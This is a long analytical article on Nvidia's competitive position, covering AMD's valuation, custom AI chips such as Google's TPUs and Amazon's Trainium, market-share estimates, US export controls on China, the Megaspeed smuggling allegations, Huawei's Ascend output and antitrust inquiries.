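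Faster growth next year can't explain much of the gap, since Nvidia forecasts 75% and AMD a little over 80%. Investors must expect AMD to keep growing for much longer. An investor who buys AMD at a market value of $850 billion, wants a return of 10% a year for five years, and expects to sell at a P/E of 20 needs its yearly profit to reach about $68 billion, seven times the current pace. For the same return and P/E, Nvidia would need $269 billion, about what it earns now.

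A sevenfold rise seems plausible because AMD's accelerator sales are under 4% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so AMD could grow a great deal by taking a small part of Nvidia's market. Its profit should also rise faster than its sales, because research costs don't grow with every chip sold. In the September quarter its operating profit rose 123% on sales growth of 45%. GAAP profit understates what AMD's business earns, since it still deducts over $500 million a quarter for the cost of past acquisitions.

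Investors react strongly to news about that growth. In August AMD beat expectations and analysts raised their forecasts, but worries about investment spending weighed on the shares (Sharma, *AMD postQ*, 2026). After the November results, the shares rose by as much as 9% in late trading (金融界, *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑*, 2026).

AMD's high multiple also depends on Nvidia's prices staying high. AMD's own claim implies that Nvidia would have to cut its prices by 35%. If competition forced accelerator prices down by that much, Nvidia's gross margin would still be about 58%, while AMD's would fall from 55% to about 31%, before counting any shares it gives to customers.

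## AI chips designed by Nvidia's own customers

AMD has to make a profit on every chip it sells, which limits how far it can undercut Nvidia. Nvidia's largest customers can also pay less by designing their own accelerators and having a factory make them. Google has used its own chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, since 2015, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta later began using their own. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first chip began shipping this year.

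### When designing a chip pays

Before a company can use its own chip, it has to pay for engineers, design software and the masks that TSMC uses to print the circuits, and it has to write compilers and kernels. These costs are about the same for a thousand chips as for a million. Google doesn't publish its costs, so the calculation below assumes $1 billion per generation. That figure is a guess, though industry estimates put the hardware design of an advanced chip at several hundred million dollars.

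After that, each chip costs far less than one from Nvidia. Google decides the overall design of a TPU, and Broadcom, an American chip company, works out the physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Ironwood, the seventh generation, costs Broadcom $4,600–5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. Broadcom therefore keeps about $7,000 a chip, from which it pays for its own design work. Epoch infers from remarks by Broadcom's managers that the company's gross margin is about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. Other estimates of Ironwood's price run from $8,000 to $13,000.

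Nvidia's B200, at about $32,000, has as much fast memory as Ironwood, and on paper the two are about equally fast with eight-bit numbers. If they did the same amount of useful work, Google would save $20,000 a chip and recover its $1 billion after 50,000 chips.

A TPU may do less useful work than its peak speed suggests, and it needs a building and electricity however much work it does. The table uses the earlier formula for a rival's matching price. It assumes that building and power cost $16,000 per chip, which is half the price of a B200, the same ratio as in Huang's figures for a gigawatt.

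| Useful work per TPU, compared with a B200 | Most a TPU is worth to Google | Chips needed to recover $1bn at $12,000 each | Same, if Google paid only the $5,000 production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $32,000 | 50,000 | 37,000 |
| 80% | $22,400 | 96,000 | 57,000 |
| 60% | $12,800 | 1.25 million | 128,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 | never | 333,000 |

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that pace, Google would recover the cost of designing its chips in under two weeks if each did 80% of the work of an Nvidia B200, and in about five months if each did 60%. A company that needed only 20,000 accelerators would lose money designing its own chip even if it were as good as Nvidia's, so very few companies try.

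Broadcom's share matters most when the chip is mediocre. It would come to about $5.6 billion a quarter on 800,000 Ironwood chips, enough to make Google look for a cheaper partner. *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year* (Liu, 2026) names MediaTek alongside Broadcom as a partner on Google's chips.

Liu also reports a claim by Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, that Google's AI servers pay for themselves in under two years, and those with Google's own chips in half that time. Kurian is selling TPUs, but the example gives a similar result. With building and power included, an Ironwood TPU costs $28,000 and an Nvidia B200 $48,000, so the TPU would need about 58% as long to earn back its cost.

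Custom chips can save money even for companies that haven't installed them. In late 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia computing by about 30% before deploying any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. Nvidia says it charges all customers the same prices, so if the estimate is right, much of the saving probably came in forms other than lower prices, such as investment from Nvidia.

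### How a TPU differs from a GPU

Each thread on a GPU fetches its own numbers from memory. A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a grid of simple cells called a systolic array. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds a third and passes the result to its neighbour.

Suppose a TPU has to multiply the row (x₁, x₂) by a matrix with top row (a, b) and bottom row (c, d). A grid of four cells already holds a, b, c and d.

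1. x₁ enters the top left cell, which calculates x₁a.
2. x₁ moves right, and the next cell calculates x₁b. At the same moment x₁a moves down to the cell that holds c. There x₂ enters, and the cell adds x₂c. The first answer, x₁a + x₂c, is finished.
3. x₁b moves down and x₂ moves right, so both reach the cell that holds d. It adds x₂d, which completes the second answer, x₁b + x₂d.

The chip read x₁ from memory once and used it in two multiplications. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so it could use each number it read in 256 multiplications. That saves a lot of electricity, because moving a number across a chip can take more energy than multiplying it. The cells also need very little control circuitry. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites figures that put the first TPU at 29 times the speed of a general-purpose processor on neural networks and 80 times its energy efficiency.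 A GPU would have come much closer to the TPU on both measures.

The TPU's grid is efficient only when it is full. A matrix with 100 columns leaves 156 of the 256 columns idle, and a program that branches often or looks up scattered data can't use the grid at all. Google's compiler has to plan the work in advance, and customers with unusual operations may need new kernels. Nvidia's tensor cores also multiply small blocks of matrices, so the two designs have become more alike. But a GPU still combines its matrix circuits with general-purpose threads, while a TPU devotes more of the chip to large matrix units.

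Google also built its own network. Each Ironwood chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and up to 9,216 chips can work as one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This design keeps the network cheap because Google doesn't need a switch between every pair of chips, but data may have to travel farther. If the 9,216 chips form a block of 16 by 24 by 24, data may have to cross 32 links to reach the farthest chip, while in Nvidia's rack it passes through a single switch. Engineers can arrange training so that much of the traffic runs between neighbours, though this is harder for mixture-of-experts models.

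### Google starts to sell its TPUs

For years, customers could use Google's TPUs only by renting them in its cloud. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would also sell whole systems to outside customers, and that Meta was another large customer.

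Anthropic's later agreement with Google and Broadcom covers 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 and runs to 2031, according to Rallies' *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*. Anthropic's stock-market filing this autumn gave dollar amounts for its commitments. Parekh (2026), in *Google's TPU Moment*, lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, and a possible $125–150 billion more between 2028 and 2031. He puts the total at roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's computing commitments. That may overstate spending on TPUs, because some of the cloud spending may not be for TPUs and Anthropic has only estimated the last amount. Only the $161.2 billion is both firmly committed and certain to be for TPUs.

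Two more customers for Google's TPUs appeared in the last week of October. Oracle, which designs no accelerators of its own, said it would rent out the eighth-generation TPUs (the 8t for training and the 8i for inference) from 2027, the first big cloud company outside Google to do so. Parekh also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, on unknown terms. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead efforts to make its best models run well on them.

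Google's parent, Alphabet, said TPU systems contributed meaningfully to the 103% growth of its cloud business in the September quarter, but gave no figure. It expects most of the revenue from its signed agreements to arrive in 2027, according to a summary of its accounts by The Primer Desk. Nvidia's 2026 sales therefore show little of the effect so far.

Broadcom's results give a better idea of the volume. Its AI chip revenue was $10.8 billion in the quarter to early May, according to Telecompaper's *Broadcom Q2 semiconductor revenue from AI climbs 143%*. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports $16.7 billion for the next quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and a Broadcom forecast of $21.7 billion for the one after. Roughly a third of this revenue has usually come from networking equipment. The rest also includes chips for OpenAI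 and Meta, and shipments of those are rising too, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more, but he wasn't sure customers would have data centres ready for the chips.

Outside buyers pay more for TPUs than Google does, which limits the damage to Nvidia. Suppose a TPU does 80% of a B200's work. If a customer could buy one for $12,000, Nvidia could charge that customer at most $19,000 for a B200. If Google and Broadcom charged $20,000 for the TPU, Nvidia could charge up to $29,000, and its gross margin on the chip would fall only from 80% to about 78%. Nvidia's high prices also benefit Google by letting it charge more for TPUs. That could change if Google came to prefer having many more TPU users to earning a high margin.

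### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and designs its Trainium chips there. It still uses outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that each Trainium2, introduced in late 2024, cost Amazon about $4,000. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, so Amazon paid roughly $6,000 for the speed of one H100, when Nvidia was selling H100s for about $25,000. Google pays about $5,200 for the same speed with its Ironwood chips, even including Broadcom's margin, but Ironwood is a year newer than Trainium2.

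Amazon said in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had arrived and that customers had reserved all of them. Epoch estimates that about a million were at two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Trainium's success so far depends heavily on Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor. Trainium3, which is almost twice as fast as Trainium2, went on general sale in December 2025, but Amazon hasn't said how many it has installed. OpenAI has also agreed to use Amazon's chips.

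Microsoft's current chip is the Maia 200, and Meta's series is called MTIA. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* lists both among the chips built mainly for inference. Meta began with chips that rank posts and advertisements. It spent about $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, while Google spent $7–7.5 billion. Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, neither publishes a number, and neither is known to sell its chips to others. Meta has also ordered AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which suggests that its own chips don't yet meet its needs.

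### Leading models trained without Nvidia

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says TPUs also do nearly all of Anthropic's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text (龙, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*). Patel is well informed, but he is an outsider, and Anthropic hasn't published how it divides pretraining among chips. Claude also runs on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake.

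Google and Anthropic develop two of the three strongest families of models mostly on chips that Nvidia didn't make. The third, OpenAI's, still depends predominantly on Nvidia, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. Google and Anthropic show that a developer can do its most demanding work without Nvidia. But both employ specialists whom most of Nvidia's customers couldn't hire, and Google needed a decade to reach this point.

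### Computing power by chip designer

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of how the AI chip market divides. It starts from what each company discloses. For Nvidia, it divides AI hardware revenue by estimated prices. For TPUs, it divides its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom by the estimated price per chip. For Amazon, it relies mostly on the company's own chip count.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed with eight-bit numbers by that of an H100. An Ironwood chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Epoch estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The table divides that total, using Epoch's share estimate from the start of 2026 for Nvidia's row and the remainder for the last row.

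| Chip designer | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12–13 million | somewhat over 60% |
| Google | about 4 million | about 20% |
| Amazon | about 1 million | about 5% |
| AMD, Huawei and others | 2–3 million | 10–15% |

Google's figure, which Longform reports from Epoch AI's data, counts the TPUs it owned. Google also owned about a million H100-equivalents in other companies' chips, and Epoch AI found that this made it the largest owner of AI computing power in the world.

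Most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable. Huang said Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Epoch's model gave 2.5 million. Amazon's are the least reliable. Epoch first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed a few weeks later.

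Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Better software, faster memory and better links between chips probably account for much of the difference. If Nvidia's racks gained more from these than TPUs did, Nvidia's share of the useful work is higher than the table shows.

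The trend in 2026 favours Google. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the whole market's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies sales of roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 3.5 million in an average quarter. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so an average quarter in 2026 would be about 8.7 million. TPUs would then be between a fifth and a quarter of the latest quarter's sales. If the smaller designers kept their share, Nvidia's would be close to 60% or slightly below. That shift is smaller than the error in the estimates, so it is not enough to show that Nvidia's share is collapsing.

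### How Nvidia's share can fall while its sales double

A company loses market share when its sales grow more slowly than the market, even if they grow quickly. If the market grew from 100 units to 250 in a year and Nvidia's sales grew from 62 to 140, its sales would more than double but its share would fall from 62% to 56%.

Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to its July quarter, from $41.1 billion to $89.0 billion. Broadcom's quarterly AI chip revenue more than tripled, from about $5.2 billion to $16.7 billion, in the year to a quarter that ended a week later.

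| Quarter ending around the start of August | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data centres | $41.1bn | $89.0bn | $47.9bn |
| Broadcom, AI chips | $5.2bn | $16.7bn | $11.5bn |
| Nvidia's share of the two | 89% | 84% | |

Nvidia lost five points of share to a company whose AI business tripled, but Nvidia's own sales grew by four times as many dollars. It hadn't lost share this way in 2025. Epoch estimates that Google's spending on TPUs rose by about two-thirds that year, almost exactly as fast as Nvidia's total sales.

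Nvidia can lose share without losing sales or margin as long as demand for AI computing exceeds what the industry can supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The TPUs that Google installs today mostly do work that no Nvidia chip was available to do. When supply catches up, TPUs will compete with Nvidia's GPUs for the same work, and a falling share will start to reduce Nvidia's sales or margin.

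Introl repeats a forecast that Nvidia's share of inference could drop from over 90% to 20–30% by 2028. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies expect. Broadcom's AI revenue should reach about $58 billion in its fiscal 2026, and Tan has said it could double the next year, to around $115 billion. Nvidia's own forecast implies $742 billion over roughly the same period. Custom chips give more speed per dollar, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in revenue, but it is still far too large to fit the forecast Introl repeats.

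### Nvidia's reply

After reports in November 2025 that Meta might buy TPUs, Nvidia said publicly that it was a generation ahead of the industry and that its GPUs were more versatile than chips built for particular AI frameworks or tasks. Its supporters add that a GPU is easy to rent out or resell, while a custom chip is of little use to anyone but its owner.

Flexibility is a good argument for GPUs, but only for some buyers. Patel says DeepSeek designed its models for Nvidia's Hopper chips, so they run poorly on TPUs, which he otherwise considers excellent. He thinks Chinese open models protect Nvidia more than CUDA does, because most of them suit GPUs. A buyer who wants to run whichever open model is best next month is therefore better off with GPUs, though new kernels can recover some of the lost speed on TPUs. Google and Anthropic don't have this problem because they design their models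 with their chips in mind. Patel describes Anthropic's models as denser, which suits TPUs.

Resale value would probably offset only part of the price gap. Even if a TPU were worth nothing after four years, a B200 would have to resell for about $29,300, or 92% of its original price, to make up for costing $20,000 more, assuming a discount rate of 10%. A more ordinary resale value of 30%, or $9,600, would be worth about $6,600 today and close only a third of the gap. The current shortage has kept old GPUs unusually valuable, but an owner can't count on a shortage four years from now. Old TPUs also keep some value, because Google can rent them to cloud customers.

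Nvidia's best defense against custom chips is how quickly it releases new products. In the break-even table, a TPU that does less than about 58% of a B200's work isn't worth $12,000 to Google at any volume. So if Nvidia's next chip did more than 1.7 times the work of its last one, at the same price and power, a custom chip that only matched the last one would be a waste of money. Designing a chip takes two years or more, and a team that guesses wrong about future models can easily end up a generation behind. But Nvidia has also raised its prices, by 60% per gigawatt with Vera Rubin. If the price per chip rose by as much, the next chip would have to do 2.4 times the work to make that custom chip a waste of money.

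Nvidia claims a much larger gain for Vera Rubin. But Google also keeps releasing new chips. It introduced the sixth TPU generation in October 2024 and made Ironwood generally available in November 2025, and Broadcom is already shipping the 8i. Tan, whose company profits from each 8i it sells, says the chip matches or beats Vera Rubin, but independent tests will have to show whether he is right.

Nvidia has also tried to make sure that its chips have other buyers. Patel thinks Huang supports the new GPU-rental companies because he fears a world in which a few cloud giants own all the computing power. That fear is reasonable, since Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and four of the five make their own chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, points out that the $47.5 billion of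 Nvidia's quarterly sales outside the hyperscalers comes from buyers that build no competing chips but rely on Nvidia's financing, which Nvidia has begun to tighten. He includes the AI labs in that group, though OpenAI now has its own chip.

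## Export controls, Chinese rivals and competition law

Nvidia can lose sales even where no rival has better chips, because governments decide which countries it may sell to and can ban some of its sales practices. The US government has restricted its exports to China since 2022, the Chinese government has recently turned away chips that the US allowed, and competition authorities on three continents have questioned its conduct.

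### What the controls on China have cost

In 2022 the American government began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia kept selling there by making the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A second rule barred those in October 2023, and Nvidia then turned to the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic.

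| Fiscal year | Sales billed to China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1bn | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8bn | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3bn | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1bn | 13% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved even though sales there more than doubled, because sales elsewhere grew faster. The drop was sharper in the data-centre business, where China and a few other restricted countries accounted for 20–25% of sales before October 2023 and a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter after the new export rule.

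Besides taking a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips in 2025, Nvidia failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders in the April quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. That summer the US government offered licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia sold very few.

In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington had licensed more buyers by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed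 each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-approved AI chips to China in the October quarter and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no data-centre processors for China.

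The sales earned less profit than their size suggests. Washington collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. If Nvidia bore all of it, a gross margin of 75% would shrink to 50%, and the $2.4 billion of sales would have brought in about $1.2 billion of gross profit, or 1.4% of the quarter's total. In that case, Nvidia would have to raise the price by a third to earn as much per chip as before.

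Beijing did at least as much as Washington to keep the number small. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports. At $25,000 each, about what an H100 used to cost, they would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia would face another write-down if it still owned them and couldn't sell them elsewhere. There is no sign in its November margin forecast that it expects one, and other customers are short of chips.

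In August 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that Nvidia could sell about $50 billion a year in China if it could compete there. At Nvidia's present net margin, those sales would bring in $28 billion of profit, which at its December P/E would add about $360 billion of market value. Deducting the 25% payment lowers that to about $220 billion. Even this overstates what Nvidia loses now by not selling there, because each H200 uses memory and packaging that could go into a chip for another customer, and Nvidia already expects to leave part of next year's demand unmet. The loss will be much larger once supply catches up.

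### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a GPU without importing it by renting time on a machine in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. American rules placed few restrictions on this until last month.

A rule that took effect on 19 November changes this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese parents. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. About 330 B200s,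 costing roughly $11 million, would also reach it. Chips at linked sites count together. The rule therefore covers almost any cluster on which a company could train a serious model.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user has an American parent company. Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a local cloud company needs one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February to obtain a licence.

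Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of its revenue depends on such customers. It issued its current forecasts on 17 November, the day after the government released the text, so it presumably expects to sell the chips elsewhere. That will be harder if the rule spreads to more countries after supply improves. Such a spread would threaten the share price more than the loss of data-centre sales in China, which Nvidia has already removed from its quarterly forecast.

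Politics also favours tighter rules. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule. According to the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in its account of a private interview (*Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview*, 2026), Nvidia's top lawyer said he had given Alibaba, ByteDance and others the bureau's draft security conditions for H200 sales, and that the Chinese companies had edited them.

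### Megaspeed and the smuggling allegations

Most of the smuggling allegations concern Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed bought nearly $12 billion of advanced chips from Nvidia between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a letter to Huang published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on 2 December. That is about 6% of Nvidia's sales in those months. The letter is from the senior Democrats on the finance and banking committees, who expect to chair them from January.

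*Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department has investigated it since 2024, and the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department wants evidence from Nvidia, which does not mean that Nvidia is a target.

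Huang had earlier said there was no evidence of smuggling to China, but on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips there (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. In his written statement, he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

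| Claim | What is established | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips reach China illegally | Huang accepts that smuggling happens | How many chips, and through whom |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | It bought about $12bn of them, and American agencies are investigating | Whether it diverted any; it denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia knew and kept selling | Nvidia eventually blocked Megaspeed | What executives knew, and when |
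| Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, spied for China | She and Jensen Huang, who are not related, had an affair | Singapore found too little evidence of espionage but barred her from returning; China denies it |

The date of the block matters to the third claim, but sources differ on it. The senators' letter and a Wall Street Journal report put it in June 2025. In the House committee's summary, Teter says he ordered the block in October 2025 and that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in the region about it. If he is right, computers with Nvidia chips could have kept reaching Megaspeed for some time after June.

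Megaspeed's purchases can't explain Nvidia's present profit, because Nvidia's quarterly sales have doubled since October 2025. Nvidia could also afford a fine. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export, so even if Nvidia had sold all of Megaspeed's chips illegally, the maximum would be about $24 billion, or 33 days of net profit. Losing the right to export would be far worse, but no official has publicly proposed it.

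### How Singapore left the accounts

Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $6.8 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024 and $23.6 billion, or 18% of the total, in fiscal 2025. In the quarter to July 2025 they accounted for $10.2 billion, or 22%. From the next quarter, Nvidia reported revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead and no longer listed Singapore separately.

Senators suspect that Nvidia made the change to hide its business with Megaspeed. Huang told them the new method was more useful to shareholders. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called 22% of revenue significant, Huang answered that it had "never been 22 percent", according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). Nvidia's filing put the share at 22% by billing location. Huang is right if he meant where the chips were shipped, since Nvidia's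 fiscal 2025 report showed that less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped to Singapore.

Huang also said the change helped shareholders see where the chips were going. John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, disputes this in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026), because a customer's chips may not be where its headquarters is. A table of sales by customer headquarters may reveal more about Chinese companies that buy through Singapore, but it can't show whether a Singaporean company sent its machines to China.

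Dina cites the Financial Times for a much larger figure of $104 billion in revenue booked through Singapore when Nvidia stopped the disclosure. Revenue of $10.2 billion a quarter would come to only about $41 billion a year, so the two figures must measure different things. The larger one may include sales to other countries that pass through Nvidia's own Singaporean unit.

No authority has found that the change misled investors, though the SEC's inquiry is still open. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, told Rogelberg that public information isn't enough to tell whether concerns about Megaspeed caused the change. Huang has promised the banking committee figures for sales and shipments to Southeast Asia, which should be more informative than the old table.

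### What Huawei can make

Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips turn mainly to Huawei, a phone and telecoms equipment maker that also designs the Ascend accelerators. Its Ascend 910C joins two processor chips in one package and does about 800 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, four-fifths of the speed of Nvidia's H200. Its successor, the 950, does eight-bit calculations at about half the H200's speed. Huawei rates the 950 at 2,000 trillion four-bit calculations a second, while Nvidia rates its Rubin chip at 35,000 trillion.

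Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips with optical cables. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that the system was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's first 72-GPU Blackwell rack but drew almost four times the power. China has enough electricity to accept this, but the system would be a poor choice for an American data centre that can't get more power.

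Manufacturing holds Huawei back more than design does. US rules keep it from using TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC has to expose each layer of a chip several times with older machines, which is slow and spoils more chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. The United States barred the sale of this memory to China in December 2024, and Huawei has since relied on old stocks while developing its own memory.

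Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend processor chips in 2026. If it met that plan and each chip did 40% of an H100's work, the total would be about 640,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 2% of the 35 million or so that the industry will sell this year, judging by Epoch AI's growth estimates. Broadcom shipped three times as many H100-equivalents for Google in a single quarter.

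The H200s in Hong Kong have nearly as much combined computing power as all the AI chips Huawei hoped to make in 2026. Beijing has refused to let most of them into mainland China in order to protect its own chip industry, giving up computing power equal to about a year of Huawei's production.

### Do the controls protect Nvidia or create a rival?

Huang has argued for years that the controls harm America. He told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His commercial argument is that developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will learn to work without CUDA. Huawei has been making CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, open-source. Chinese companies that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find bugs and write kernels that help the companies that use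 them next, so Huawei gets the network effect that Nvidia has elsewhere.

This could also hurt Nvidia outside China, where Dylan Patel thinks Chinese open models now help keep customers on its GPUs. If DeepSeek and its competitors design future models for Ascend chips, a company in Brazil or Indonesia may find that the best free model runs most cheaply on Huawei's hardware.

Supporters of the controls mainly want to limit China's military and AI developers and care little about Nvidia's market share, but their case also bears on Nvidia's profit. Huawei does not have enough chips to meet demand, so letting Nvidia into China would do little to slow Huawei's growth in the next few years. Beijing also restricted the H200 after Washington had approved it, which suggests that China would have built up Huawei even without the controls. James, writing in August, thought the chips had come too late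 because Chinese suppliers had already taken the market.

Both sides tend to treat several export controls as one. The bans on chip-printing machines and advanced memory protect Nvidia by keeping Huawei's output low, but the ban on selling finished GPUs gives Huawei customers. Nvidia would profit most if Washington kept the first two bans and dropped the GPU ban, but there is little chance of that after the December hearing.

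Huawei is therefore unlikely to reduce Nvidia's sales outside China noticeably before 2028, when its planned production will still be small. It matters more to Nvidia's value than to those sales, because a large part of that value comes from profits more than ten years away. A decade might be enough for China to solve its manufacturing problems, and customers with no alternative would have been using its software throughout that time.

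### The competition cases

Under competition law, authorities have to show that a company used its power to keep rivals out, not just that it is large. A company can do this by tying, which means refusing to sell one product, or charging more for it, unless the customer also buys another.

| Authority | Alleged conduct | Stage by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Penalising buyers that also use rivals' chips; better supply and prices for those that buy whole systems | Inquiry that the press had reported since 2024; no lawsuit |
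| European Commission | Tying GPUs to networking equipment | Questions to customers and rivals in late 2024; no formal case |
| French competition authority | Abuse of its position in graphics cards | Raid in September 2023; Reuters expected charges in 2024, but the authority had published none |
| China's market regulator | Breaking the conditions on the Mellanox purchase | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025; no penalty |

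In response to the American and European complaints, Nvidia says that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. It says its policy is to charge customers equal prices and supply finished data centres first, but the shortage makes this hard to check. If a customer ordered AMD's chips and then waited longer for Nvidia's, Nvidia might have been punishing it, or the customer's data centre might not have been finished.

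In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority also warned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that buy its chips. In 2026 the Justice Department added questions about the purchase of Hugging Face.

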